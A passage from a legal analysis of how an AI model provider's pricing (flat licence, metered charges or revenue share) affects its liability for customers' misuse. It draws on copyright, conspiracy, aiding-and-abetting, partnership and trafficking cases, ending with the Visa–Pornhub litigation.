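In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent Cox Communications, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices that people were using its connections to share pirated music. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite requests and ended with closing the account. In those two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. In an earlier case, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, had ruled that Cox did not qualify for the safe harbour because of how it handled repeat infringers.

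The record companies sued in 2018. A jury found Cox liable for both vicarious and contributory infringement. It also found the infringement wilful, which raises the maximum award from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. The jury awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, about $1 billion in total.

In 2024 the Fourth Circuit rejected the finding of vicarious infringement against Cox. Subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, and Cox would have received the same fees if all of them had stopped infringing. The record companies pointed out that file-sharing made up 13 percent of Cox's traffic, and that subscribers with 20 or more infringement notices paid higher fees for using more data. The judges replied that these subscribers might have wanted faster connections for legal streaming or video games. The record companies had not shown that customers chose Cox,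 or paid it more, because they could infringe.

The same judges upheld the finding of contributory infringement, partly because the jury had seen evidence that Cox, to avoid losing revenue, kept serving people it expected to infringe again. The subscription fees were not a direct benefit from infringement, but they were evidence of why Cox tolerated it. These findings are consistent because Cox would have lost nothing if its subscribers had stopped infringing, but would have lost their entire fees by closing their accounts. The photo app's provider is in the same position under a flat licence.

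Both sides asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Sony asked whether a vicarious infringer must profit from the infringement itself, or only from the business in which it happens. In June 2025 the Court declined to hear that question and agreed to hear only Cox's appeal, so the vicarious test was not before it. The Fourth Circuit's ruling on flat fees still stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it.

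On March 25, 2026, the Court ruled unanimously for Cox on contributory infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that its service was "tailored to that infringement," meaning it has no substantial lawful use. Cox had discouraged infringement, and internet access has many lawful uses. Cox was not liable merely because it knew some accounts were being used to infringe and failed to cut them off.

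Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had limited liability too much. Sotomayor would still have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, which require an intention to help the wrongdoer succeed. Courts can sometimes infer that intention when a defendant is substantially certain of the result and goes ahead anyway. The notices Cox received identified only a connection, which might serve a family, a hospital or a university residence, so Cox did not have that certainty about any particular person. Sotomayor also warned that internet providers now had little reason to follow the safe harbour rules.

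Ochoa objects that the majority ignored the difference between selling a product and providing a service. A company that sells a video recorder is not involved in how the buyer uses it afterward, but an internet provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can respond to what it learns. This objection seems even stronger for an AI provider that processes each request on its own machines.

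In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit held that an operator contributes to infringement if it learns of specific pirated material on its system and leaves it there. That rule is hard to reconcile with the later one in *Cox*. The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to sue AI companies and online marketplaces over their users' infringement.

Cox welcomed the ruling as confirmation that internet providers "are not copyright police," according to PBS's *Supreme Court sides with Cox in copyright battle with record labels*. But copyright owners can still claim vicarious infringement, and Ochoa expects them to focus on it. Most courts say a company has control if it can end a customer's access, so Ochoa thinks Cox would probably have lost the vicarious claim if it had benefited financially from the infringement. How a company charges therefore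 matters more after the ruling. But Ochoa also thinks the Court's reasoning should make vicarious claims against internet access providers equally doubtful.

### Profit and knowledge in Europe

European Union law has used profit as a reason to presume knowledge. In *GS Media* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Dutch website that had linked to leaked photographs taken for *Playboy* and ignored the publisher's requests to stop. The Court held that people who link to material posted without the owner's consent can infringe copyright if they knew, or should have known, that the posting was unlawful. If someone posts such a link for profit, a court must presume that they knew, unless they prove otherwise. The Court reasoned that someone who links for profit can be expected to check first that the material was posted lawfully.

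The website was liable for its own act of linking, so this was not secondary liability. The Court used profit as a reason to presume knowledge, which American vicarious infringement does not require. The presumption would apply whether a website sold flat subscriptions or took commissions. In a 2021 case about YouTube and the file-hosting company Cyando, the Court refused to presume that platforms deliberately took part in their users' infringement just because they operated for profit.

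### A flat licence, a meter and a revenue share

The photo app's sexual images mostly raise legal questions outside copyright. Suppose instead that the 40,000 problem images are copies of protected cartoon characters, that the app is the direct infringer, and that the provider doesn't know about them. Suppose also that the provider can block the images and close the app's account, which a court would probably regard as control. The remaining question under American law is whether the provider profits directly from the infringement.

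| Contract | Monthly income the provider would lose if the copying stopped | Direct financial benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat licence | $0 | Probably not, unless the copying attracts customers |
| Metered pricing | $1,200 | Unsettled |
| Revenue share | $1,200, or about $3,100 if infringers pay triple | Probably, if the app sells images one by one |

The flat licence resembles Cox's subscriptions, since the provider would receive the same $15,000 if the copying stopped. But a flat fee can still be a direct benefit if infringement attracts the customer. If the app chose this model because it was unusually good at copying cartoon characters, the owner of the characters could argue that the provider earned the whole licence fee because of that ability. The argument is weaker if the copying attracted people to the app but didn't influence the app's choice of model. The app's users pay the provider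 nothing, unlike the shoppers at the flea market, who paid Cherry Auction themselves.

Legal authorities conflict on whether metered charges are a direct benefit. The Fourth Circuit considered what Cox would have earned if the infringement had stopped, and by that measure the provider's $1,200 is a direct benefit. The Senate committee, however, did not regard ordinary usage-based charges as a direct benefit. Its report was explaining the safe harbour, but the Ninth Circuit also relied on it when applying the vicarious liability test to AOL. A court could reasonably follow either approach.

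A revenue share on individual sales is closest to Green's commission. The provider would receive 15 percent of the price of every infringing image, and the owner of the characters would not need to prove why anyone used the app. Even a 1 percent share could be enough, because the benefit does not have to be substantial. To escape liability, the provider would have to use its power to police "to its fullest extent," a phrase from the Napster decision that the Ninth Circuit repeats in its commentary for juries. In copyright cases, a revenue share can therefore give a provider a stronger legal reason to police than a flat licence would, even if the provider's knowledge and control are the same under both.

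The app's own pricing could change this result. Suppose it sells $10 subscriptions, and 400 of its 10,000 subscribers make all the infringing images. The provider receives $600 a month from those 400, but it would receive the same amount if they kept subscribing and made only lawful images. The owner of the characters would have to show that the 400 subscribed in order to copy, and evidence of that kind was missing in the cases against AOL and Cox.

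A share of revenue is also not enough for vicarious liability without control. If the provider gave the app's developer a copy of the model to run on the developer's own machines, and kept no right to inspect or stop what the app did, it could collect 15 percent of every sale and still not be vicariously liable. The law requires control over the infringement itself. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), Visa was not liable for infringing websites whose payments it processed, because it lacked that control.

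A provider could also try to avoid the test by replacing its 15 percent share with a flat fee, reset every month to 15 percent of the previous month's sales. An infringing sale in March would still increase the payment in April, so a court that shared the Second Circuit's concern about dummy concessions would probably treat this contract as a revenue share.

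## When does the law treat a supplier's stake as joining the wrong?

Under copyright's vicarious liability rule, a company can be liable regardless of what it knew or intended. Under most other American rules a provider might face, a supplier is liable only if it joined the customer's wrong in some way, and its income from the customer matters mainly as evidence that it did. Judges worked out how to weigh that evidence in criminal cases against suppliers of sugar, morphine and telephone answering services.

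### Sugar and morphine

In 1937 and 1938, distillers set up about 22 illegal stills around Utica, New York, using sugar, yeast and cans from local wholesalers. One wholesaler, Joseph Falcone, bought 8,600 bags of sugar in about six months and did far more business while the stills were running than before or after. A jury convicted him and four other suppliers of conspiracy. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Second Circuit reversed their convictions, even though it assumed they knew about the stills. Judge Learned Hand wrote that, besides knowing of the buyer's crime, a seller must promote the venture, "make it his own" and have a stake in its outcome to be guilty of conspiracy.

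The U.S. Supreme Court agreed on a narrower ground in *United States v. Falcone* (1940). The evidence did not show that the suppliers knew of the distillers' conspiracy, and nobody can join a conspiracy without knowing it exists.

Falcone earned more when the stills were busy, but Hand did not count this as a stake. A provider on metered pricing likewise earns more when an abusive app is busy. Another supplier, Alberico, refused a distiller credit, saying, "I could not trust you, because your business is too risky." Prosecutors used the remark to show that Alberico knew about the still, but it also shows that he wanted his money whether or not the still succeeded. A provider that takes 15 percent of an app's revenue accepts the kind of risk that Alberico refused.

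A seller can also acquire a stake by hiding a customer's crime. In *United States v. Pecoraro*, another case about distillers, a seller named Gross illegally failed to report his sales to them. Gross wanted only the profit from those sales, but the judges held that he had a stake "an indifferent seller" lacks, because he had committed a crime to keep the distillers in business.

In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supplier that sold drugs by mail. One customer, John Tate, was a doctor in a South Carolina community of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. By late 1939 Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, enough for 400 average doses a day, and distributing them illegally.

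In 1936 the federal Bureau of Narcotics warned Direct Sales that convicted doctors were using it as a source. The country had more than 1,350 drug wholesalers, yet about 27 percent of the 204 convicted doctors were Direct Sales customers. The company stopped advertising lots of 5,000 tablets but kept its bulk discounts, and it once sent Tate a letter with a red sticker suggesting that he stock up.

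The justices found "informed and interested cooperation." They also found a "stake in the venture," which they thought relevant to conspiracy but perhaps not essential. The stake was the profit that Direct Sales knew it could make only by encouraging Tate's illegal trade. Direct Sales took no share of Tate's income. He paid less than $2 for a hundred tablets and resold them for $4 to $8. In AI terms, Direct Sales used metered pricing with a volume discount.

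The kind of product also mattered. A large order for morphine is much stronger evidence about the buyer than a large order for sugar, because the law restricts morphine's sale and the lawful market is small. The justices suggested that even a seller of restricted goods might knowingly supply a lawbreaker for some time without joining a conspiracy, as long as the seller did nothing to encourage the purchases.

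A general image model is more like sugar, while a hacking model that a provider sells only to approved customers is more like morphine, because an unusual order from an approved customer is a clearer warning. But a court might give the restriction less weight if it comes from the provider's own policy rather than from the law.

### What a court can infer from a supplier's business

In 1967, the California Court of Appeal brought these cases together in *People v. Lauria*. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service whose subscribers included, by his own count, 9 or 10 prostitutes. He knew that one of them was a prostitute because he had been her customer, and that she paid for 500 calls a month. "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them," he told the police. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution. The court held that he knew about the crime, but that the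 evidence did not show he intended to further it.

Prosecutors can prove intent directly, for example by showing that a supplier advised customers on how to use a service illegally. The judges said a companion case against another answering service had such evidence. Without it, they were willing to infer intent from the supplier's knowledge of the crime in three circumstances, all of which give the supplier a special interest in the crime.

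One is a stake in the venture, which a supplier can acquire by charging an inflated price. In an English case from 1957, a man let a woman he knew to be a prostitute use a room from 9 p.m. to 2 a.m. for £3 a night. The rent was so high that the court held a jury could find he was living on her earnings. Nobody showed that Lauria charged prostitutes inflated prices.

The photo app's provider would invite the same inference if it knew what people used the loosely filtered tier for and took a higher percentage from it. A uniform 15 percent is harder to classify. If abusers pay triple, the provider receives about 2.6 cents from each ordinary image and 7.8 cents from each abusive one. A prosecutor could call the extra 5.2 cents an inflated charge. The provider could reply that it set one rate for all sales and that the app chose the prices. This dispute wouldn't arise under metered pricing, because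 the provider would receive 3 cents for either image.

Courts can also infer intent when a product or service has no lawful use. The judges mentioned marked cards sold to casinos, and a wire service whose racing information was useful only to illegal bookmakers. An answering service has lawful uses, even for customers who receive many calls at odd hours, since these may include nurses and entertainers. A general image model and the photo app also have many lawful uses. But if a provider built a special version of its model for an app that only undressed people in photographs, a court could infer intent even if the provider charged a flat fee.

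The remaining circumstance is an excessive volume of business. The customer may buy far more than any lawful business needs, as Tate did, or illegal uses may account for much of the supplier's own sales. A provider that bills by the image can notice a customer's excess from its billing records. If an app for estate agents with 200 houses on its books requested 100,000 pictures of people in a month, the provider would have good reason to ask why. Abuse is less likely to make up much of a large provider's sales. For a provider that earns $50 million a month, the $1,200 from the photo app's abusive images is about one dollar in every 42,000. It would be a larger share for a small provider with a few apps of this kind.

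When the crime is serious, knowledge alone may be enough to make a supplier guilty. The judges thought that an answering service might be guilty if it knowingly kept taking messages for heroin dealers or people collecting a ransom. They refused to extend this to misdemeanors, which then included prostitution, and left open whether it applied to some felonies. By this reasoning, a provider that knew an app was making sexual images of children and kept serving it would risk prosecution, regardless of how the provider was paid.

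The judges also suggested that the authorities could license answering services and revoke the licences of those that tolerated prostitution. Regulators could then have required Lauria to police his customers without proving that he wanted them to break the law.

### Helping a wrong in civil law

Victims who sue for damages can rely on *aiding and abetting*, which means knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrong. The leading case began in 1980, when a burglar named Bernard Welch killed Michael Halberstam during a break-in. According to Whittemore's *Halberstam v. Welch*, Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, kept track of the goods in their basement, did secretarial work and accepted cheques from his buyers. By 1978 the couple together made more than $1 million a year. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held Hamilton liable for the killing, although she had not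 been there.

The court required that the person who received the help committed a wrong that caused an injury, that the helper was generally aware of playing a part in illegal activity, and that the helper knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. To decide whether help is substantial, courts consider the nature of the act, the amount of help, the helper's presence, relation to the wrongdoer and state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

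Financial gain is not on either list. The couple's income made it harder to believe that Hamilton did not know what Welch was doing, but she was a helper because of the work she did for him. A five-year revenue-sharing contract might likewise be evidence of a close and lasting relationship between a provider and an app, but a five-year contract at a fixed price would show much the same thing.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this framework to large technology companies. After a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, one victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal anti-terrorism law. The family alleged that the companies had knowingly let ISIS use their platforms to recruit and raise money, and profited from advertisements on its posts.

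The justices unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, their relationship with it was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent," and the family had not connected ISIS's use of the platforms to this attack. The companies earned advertising money on ISIS posts, as they did on everyone else's, but that did not make them participants. The justices also found no duty for communication services to cut off customers who use them for illegal ends. Even if that duty existed, they said, breaking it would not make such distant inaction knowing and substantial help.

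The family also accused Google of sharing advertising revenue with ISIS through YouTube. In this claim, the money went to the wrongdoer, so the payment itself could count as help. The claim failed because the family did not state in their complaint how much Google had paid, how many accounts it had approved or what those accounts' videos contained.

This part of the case could matter when a revenue share replaces an upfront charge. If a provider let the photo app use its model in return for only a percentage of later sales, it would be financing the app, which could start operating even if its owner could not afford $15,000 a month. A court might then find that the provider had given more help than a seller who insisted on payment for each image.

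In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused seven American gun makers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. A federal statute bars most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, but Mexico could have continued by showing that the companies had aided and abetted the unlawful sales. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) excerpts the opinion, in which Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to "every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to make obey the law.

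The gun makers earned money on guns that reached traffickers, but through the same sales to the trade that supplied lawful buyers. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in a separate opinion that Mexico had not identified the dealers who broke the law (Howe, 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*). The ruling did not give the industry complete immunity (Just Security, *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*).

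A provider that knows only that some of its thousands of customers misuse its model is in a similar position to the gun makers. Even under a flat licence, the photo app's provider would find that comparison harder to make once it had investigated the complaints, because it would know which customer was responsible and its own machines would still be making the images.

### When sharing income creates a partnership

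Partners are generally liable for wrongs that another partner commits in the ordinary course of the partnership's business, even wrongs they knew nothing about. If a revenue share made the provider a partner in the app's business, the provider could owe the victims full compensation.

American courts once came close to treating any division of profits as a partnership. In *Bigelow et al. v. Elliot et al* (1858), the federal circuit court for the District of New Hampshire treated people who contributed money or work to a business and divided its profits as partners toward outsiders, even if their contract said they were not. Two years later, in *Cox v. Hickman*, Britain's House of Lords took a narrower view. An ironworks that could not pay its debts had kept trading under an agreement to repay its creditors out of profits. The Lords held that receiving those payments did not make the creditors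 partners.

The modern American rule lies between these positions. Most states have adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Partnership Act, a model law that defines a partnership as two or more people carrying on a business for profit as co-owners, whether or not they intend to form a partnership. Anyone who receives a share of the profits is presumed to be a partner, unless the share is payment for something else, such as a debt, rent or an independent contractor's services. Sharing gross returns (income before expenses) does not by itself establish a partnership.

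The photo app has $25,000 a month left after paying for everything except the model. A 60 percent share of that would pay the provider $15,000, the same as its revenue share. If the app's other costs rose from $75,000 to $90,000, the provider would still get $15,000 under the revenue share, leaving the app with a $5,000 loss, but only $6,000 under the profit share. A provider with a share of profits therefore has an owner's interest in the app's costs as well as its sales, while a revenue share depends only on sales.

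Most provider contracts are on the safer side of this line. A per-token charge is the price of a service, a flat licence fee pays for access, and a percentage of sales is a share of gross returns. Drug royalties are usually a percentage of net sales, meaning sales after discounts and returns but before most of the company's costs. Even a provider that took a share of profits could argue that the share was payment for its services.

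A supplier can also hold powers to police a customer without becoming its partner. In *Martin v. Peyton* (1927), three investors lent securities to a struggling New York brokerage in return for 40 percent of its profits, up to a limit. They could inspect the firm's books and veto business they thought too speculative. New York's highest court held that they were lenders protecting their loan. A provider that reserved the right to audit the photo app and block dangerous features could make a similar argument.

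This protection has a limit. In *A. Gay Jenson Farms v. Cargill* (1981), Minnesota's highest court held the grain company Cargill liable for the debts of a local grain dealer it financed. Cargill had become so involved in running the dealer's business that the court treated the dealer as its agent. A provider that took over an app's daily decisions would face the same risk, whether it earned a percentage or a fixed fee.

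Douglas (1929) linked the question of who is liable as a partner to the reasons for making employers pay for their workers' accidents. On this reasoning, harm is a cost of business that the business can pass on to its customers. This fits the app better than the provider, because the app sets the price of its images.

A franchise company, such as a hotel or restaurant chain, typically licenses its name and methods to a local owner for a percentage of gross sales. This royalty alone does not make the company a partner in the local business. Courts usually ask whether the company controlled the activity that caused the harm. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), a worker at a franchised restaurant said that a supervisor had sexually harassed her. Although Domino's set detailed rules for its pizzas and brand, California's highest court held that it was not liable, because the local owner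 controlled the hiring, supervision and discipline of staff.

### Benefiting from a trafficking venture

Federal human trafficking law gives more weight to financial benefit. Under section 1595 of the federal criminal code, victims can sue anyone who "knowingly benefits" from participating in a venture that they knew, or should have known, was engaged in trafficking. Victims have used this provision against hotels, software companies and, in *Fleites v. MindGeek*, the payment network Visa.

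In *Doe v. Red Roof Inns* (2021), women who said that traffickers had sold them for sex in Atlanta-area hotels sued the companies that franchised the hotels. These companies received a percentage of room revenue, including what traffickers paid. If the royalty were 5 percent, a franchisor would receive $5 from a $100 room, whether a trafficker or a tourist rented it.

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama, accepted that the companies had benefited but upheld the dismissal of the claims against them. It read "participation in a venture" as taking part in a common undertaking that involves risk and potential profit. The women had described the venture as sex trafficking, and the court found that they had not alleged that the franchisors joined the traffickers in it. In the court's view, receiving royalties and knowing about warning signs at the hotels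 did not amount to taking part.

The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, defined the venture more broadly in *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023). Salesforce sold customer-management software to Backpage, a website known for commercial sex advertisements. The plaintiff was 13 when a trafficker advertised her there. She alleged that Salesforce had tailored its software to Backpage's needs, advised the company over several years and helped it grow, when public reports had already linked the site to trafficking.

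The court allowed her case to continue. It held that the venture could be Backpage's business as a whole, so Salesforce could be liable without dealing with her trafficker or knowing about her in particular. Ongoing, tailored support could count as participation, and Salesforce's ordinary fees could count as the benefit.

The hotel companies therefore defeated the claims even though they took a percentage, while Salesforce, which took none, had to keep defending itself. Both courts ruled before any trial and assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The outcomes differed because of how each court described the venture and what the supplier had done for it. Few suppliers take part in the venture if it is defined as the trafficker's crime, but if it is defined as the customer's business, a supplier that works closely with the customer may take part without ever meeting a trafficker.

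Rulings in 2024 left this disagreement in place. In *K.H. v. Riti*, the Eleventh Circuit held that a motel owner did not join a trafficking venture by renting out rooms and failing to intervene. In *Doe v. Apple*, the D.C. Circuit rejected claims against technology companies whose supply chains included cobalt that children had allegedly been forced to mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The court held that an ordinary purchase is not participation in a venture with the seller. In *A.B. v. Salesforce*, the Fifth Circuit let other Backpage victims pursue claims against Salesforce, but it decided only whether Section 230 protected the company and did not define participation.

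This law would apply to the photo app's provider only if the app's business involved trafficking. Abusive images alone would not be enough. If the business did involve trafficking, a provider that sold access at publicly listed prices would have a good defence even in the Seventh Circuit. A provider that had adapted its model for the app, met the app's managers every quarter and helped them attract more users would be in a position more like Salesforce's.

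### What must accompany the money

| Doctrine | Role of the supplier's income | What else the claim requires |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal conspiracy | Evidence of intent, if it differs from an ordinary seller's profit | Knowledge of the crime and an intention to further it |
| Civil aiding and abetting | Possible evidence of knowledge or a close relationship | Knowing and substantial help with the wrong |
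| Partnership | A share of profits raises a presumption, but a share of gross revenue does not | Carrying on the business as co-owners |
| Franchisor's liability for a franchisee | A royalty is not enough | Usually, control over the activity that caused the harm |
| Trafficking beneficiary liability | Some benefit is essential, but an ordinary fee can be enough | Participation in the venture, and actual knowledge or reason to know |

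A provider that replaced a token charge with 15 percent of revenue, and changed nothing else, would meet none of the requirements in the last column. But a revenue share usually brings other changes. The provider needs sales reports to calculate what the app owes, and those reports may show that one tier sells mostly abusive images. The provider may also help design features that raise sales, which could count as participation.

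Receiving only a monthly total and asking no questions would be a risky way for a provider to protect itself under the trafficking law, because a defendant can be liable for what it should have known. Criminal courts can also treat someone as having known the truth if they deliberately avoided confirming a strong suspicion.

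## What happened when payment companies were made to police merchants?

Payment companies take a small part of almost every online sale, serve millions of merchants they barely know, and can cut off any of them. American courts have usually refused to hold them liable for what those merchants sell. Regulators, campaigners and the card networks' own rules have made them police merchants anyway, so their history shows what such policing can achieve and how it can harm lawful businesses.

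### Who earns what on a card payment

A card payment involves several companies. The *issuer* is the customer's bank, the *acquirer* is the merchant's bank, and a *network* such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two. The acquirer sends the customer's details to the network, which asks the issuer to authorise the payment, as a US court explains in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* on debit cards. A *processor* such as Stripe does the technical work for the merchant.

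Suppose a merchant sells something for $100 and pays $2.50 in card fees. In a realistic but invented split, the issuer receives $1.80, the acquirer and processor share 57 cents, and the network receives 13 cents. Daily Journal's *Visa wins dismissals in antitrust, investor, customer suits in Northern California* (2025) describes an unsuccessful lawsuit in which customers attributed a 0.13 percent fee to Visa, the same rate as the network's share here.

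Each company can stop payments in a different way. The issuer can decline a single purchase, and the processor or acquirer can close the merchant's account. The network usually has no contract with the merchant, but it can fine the acquirer or order it to drop the merchant. Only the network can block a merchant from accepting any card that carries the network's brand. An acquirer that drops a merchant for serious misconduct also adds it for five years to a Mastercard database, which other acquirers check before they accept a new merchant.

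Card fees resemble a revenue share because most are a percentage of the price, so doubling the price roughly doubles the fees on each sale. But they also resemble metered pricing, since each fee pays for a service on a particular sale, at a standard rate, and often includes a fixed amount per transaction. Some debit fees are almost entirely metered. Federal rules let a large US bank collect 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the price, and sometimes another cent for fraud prevention. Without the extra cent, that is 26 cents on a $100 purchase and 21.5 cents on a $10 one.

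The amounts are much smaller than the revenue shares that AI companies have discussed. If all the photo app's customers paid by credit card at the rates above, the network would earn $130 a month from the app's $100,000 in sales. About $10 of that would come from the abusive images, while a model provider that takes 15 percent would earn $1,200 from the same images.

### *Perfect 10 v. Visa*

Perfect 10 sold photographs of nude models through a magazine and a subscription website. It complained that other websites were selling stolen copies, and that Visa, Mastercard and several other companies kept processing payments for those websites after it warned them. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Perfect 10 by two votes to one, without a trial.

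The majority thought the card companies were too far removed from the infringement to be contributory infringers. The websites infringed by copying, altering, displaying and distributing the pictures, and they could have done so without charging anyone. Card payments made infringement more profitable, which gave the websites a reason to do more of it, but the majority treated this incentive as an extra step between the payments and the infringement.

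The vicarious claim failed because the majority found that Visa did not control the copying. Visa could stop a website from taking its cards, but it could not delete a picture or take the website offline. The majority reasoned that if financial pressure counted as control, software companies and electricity suppliers might be liable too. It therefore did not need to decide whether the card fees were a direct financial benefit.

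Judge Alex Kozinski disagreed on every point. He thought the payment was part of the infringing sale, because these websites were selling pictures. Visa's rules required banks to investigate merchants they suspected of breaking the law and to drop those that had, and Kozinski thought this gave Visa all the control the test required. He had no doubt that the card companies benefited financially, because they took a cut of nearly every illegal sale.

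The two sides disagreed about whether the wrong was copying a picture or selling the copy. Payment can look like only a distant encouragement to copy, but it completes a sale. The same question decided the first stage of a much more serious case.

### The Pornhub lawsuit

Serena Fleites was 13 when her boyfriend pressed her to make a sexually explicit video and uploaded it to Pornhub without her consent. In 2021 she sued both MindGeek, which owned Pornhub, and Visa, which processed payments from MindGeek's advertisers. She alleged that MindGeek ran advertisements beside the video, took weeks to remove it after she complained, and let other users upload it again.

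In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Visa's Motion to Dismiss* (2022), Judge Cormac Carney of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California assumed that Fleites's allegations were true. He rejected her claim that Visa had itself benefited from taking part in a trafficking venture, because Visa had no dealings with her, her traffickers or her videos. But he let her proceed with the claim that Visa had conspired with MindGeek. She alleged that Visa had kept MindGeek as a merchant after learning of the abuse from its own reviews of the company, campaigners' letters and PayPal's decision to leave in 2019.

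Visa relied on the *Perfect 10* decision. Carney replied that copying can happen without payment, but that Fleites was accusing MindGeek of making money from child sexual abuse, which it could not do without being paid. On this view, Visa had supplied the tool used to complete the crime.

Carney also thought Visa had far more influence over MindGeek than it admitted. When *The New York Times* reported on abuse videos on Pornhub in December 2020, Visa suspended MindGeek. According to the complaint, MindGeek then removed more than 10 million unverified videos, over 80 percent of its content. Visa later restored its services for advertising and for MindGeek's paid sites. Visa warned that holding it responsible would upend the payments industry. Carney answered that he was asking Visa only to stop serving one large and notorious business that it allegedly knew was profiting from abuse, not to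 check billions of transactions.

In *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity*, Kelly (2022), Visa's chief executive at the time, strongly disagreed with the ruling. That year Visa and Mastercard both stopped MindGeek's advertising business from taking their cards, before any court had found either card company liable.

By 2025 the case had passed to Judge Wesley Hsu, who took a narrower view of conspiracy. On September 26 he dismissed all the claims against Visa but let Fleites try again (Konnath, *Visa Defeats Claims It Profited From Child Porn, For Now*, 2025). According to a summary by the law firm Buchalter, *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025), Hsu found that Fleites had described a company that passively went on processing payments, and that continuing a business relationship after warnings was not enough without facts showing that Visa shared an unlawful aim. The case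 against MindGeek continued in part (Mealey's, *Judge Partly Dismisses Trafficking Victim's Suit Against PornHub Owners, Visa*, 2025).

Hsu ruled differently on her next complaint. On July 9, 2026, he allowed the federal trafficking conspiracy claim against Visa to proceed, along with a claim under California's unfair competition law. He permanently dismissed the state-law civil conspiracy claim, according to Payments Dive.

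The new complaint alleged that Visa had gone beyond processing payments and agreed to help MindGeek make illegal material less visible, according to Riverfront Times' *Visa Must Stay in the Pornhub Lawsuit*. Visa and its member banks had allegedly suggested different words and descriptions for illegal content, and had lifted restrictions on payments that showed clear signs of trafficking. Hsu treated this as business advice to one selected merchant on how to avoid regulators' attention. Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments* (2026) likewise attributes the change to allegations of preferential treatment.

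The plaintiffs' lawyer, Michael Bowe, told Payments Dive that his clients also accuse Visa of waiving its usual standards for MindGeek because the company brought in so many transactions. If they can prove this, Visa's fees would explain why it made an exception. But published accounts of the ruling focus more on what Visa allegedly did for MindGeek than on why. A flat-fee supplier that gave the same advice to keep an important customer would have much the same problem.

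The case has not gone to trial. *Visa loses bid to sanction plaintiffs' lawyers in Pornhub trafficking suits* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports the latest known ruling on Visa, in which Hsu refused on July 22 to penalise the plaintiffs' lawyers over allegations that Visa called baseless. In August the Ninth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal of another victim's trafficking claims against WebGroup, which operates other pornography websites. That ruling relied partly on Section 230 and did not involve a payment company, but Visa may try to use it because the claim against Visa depends partly on what MindGeek did.

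### The lenders who earned fixed interest

Fleites also sued two investment firms, Colbeck and Redwood, that had led groups of lenders. The groups lent MindGeek hundreds of millions of dollars, allegedly at more than 20 percent interest. Because the lenders earned interest and Visa earned fees on transactions, comparing the rulings is close to comparing fixed pay with a percentage.

Hsu dismissed the claims against both firms in the *Amended Order re Colbeck and Redwood Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found it implausible that lenders whose interest income did not rise with MindGeek's traffic would encourage crimes that could endanger their repayment. Their lack of an ownership stake also counted against a shared aim. His other reasons were that the loan contracts prohibited unlawful conduct, that an audit had praised MindGeek's checks on videos as "best-in-class," and that the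 complaint identified no report from which the lenders would have learned otherwise.

The lenders charged fixed interest but still had reason to care about MindGeek's sales, because MindGeek had to earn enough to pay them 20 percent. Fleites alleged that it could do so only by leaving its content unpoliced, and that the lenders could charge so much because its reputation had scared other lenders away. Hsu was not persuaded, although the high rate resembles the inflated price that California judges treated as a possible stake in crime in the answering-service case.

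In the same order, Hsu wrote that even Visa's alleged conduct, which was closer to the abuse than the loans were, did not show an intention to help. Visa's percentage was therefore not enough for the court to treat it differently from the lenders in 2025. The court did so only in July 2026, when Visa had to stay in the case and Hsu dismissed Colbeck for good in the *Order Granting CB Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). Riverfront Times reports that he also dismissed Redwood and that the plaintiffs planned to appeal.

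Fleites had alleged that Colbeck too had helped MindGeek, with Colbeck's founders directing its expansion and negotiating its purchases of other companies under a consulting agreement. Hsu rejected this because Fleites gave no specific facts about how the agreement gave Colbeck control, and because her earlier complaints had said that MindGeek's owners were in charge. The difference between Visa and Colbeck therefore lies mainly in how convincingly she alleged special help. The form of payment was a secondary point in the lenders' favor.

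The Colbeck order also suggests why the federal conspiracy claim against Visa could proceed when the state claim did not. The federal law covers an agreement to benefit from a trafficking venture, while the state claim required an agreement to commit particular wrongs. Those wrongs depended on how MindGeek had handled each plaintiff's videos.

### Duties that do not depend on complicity

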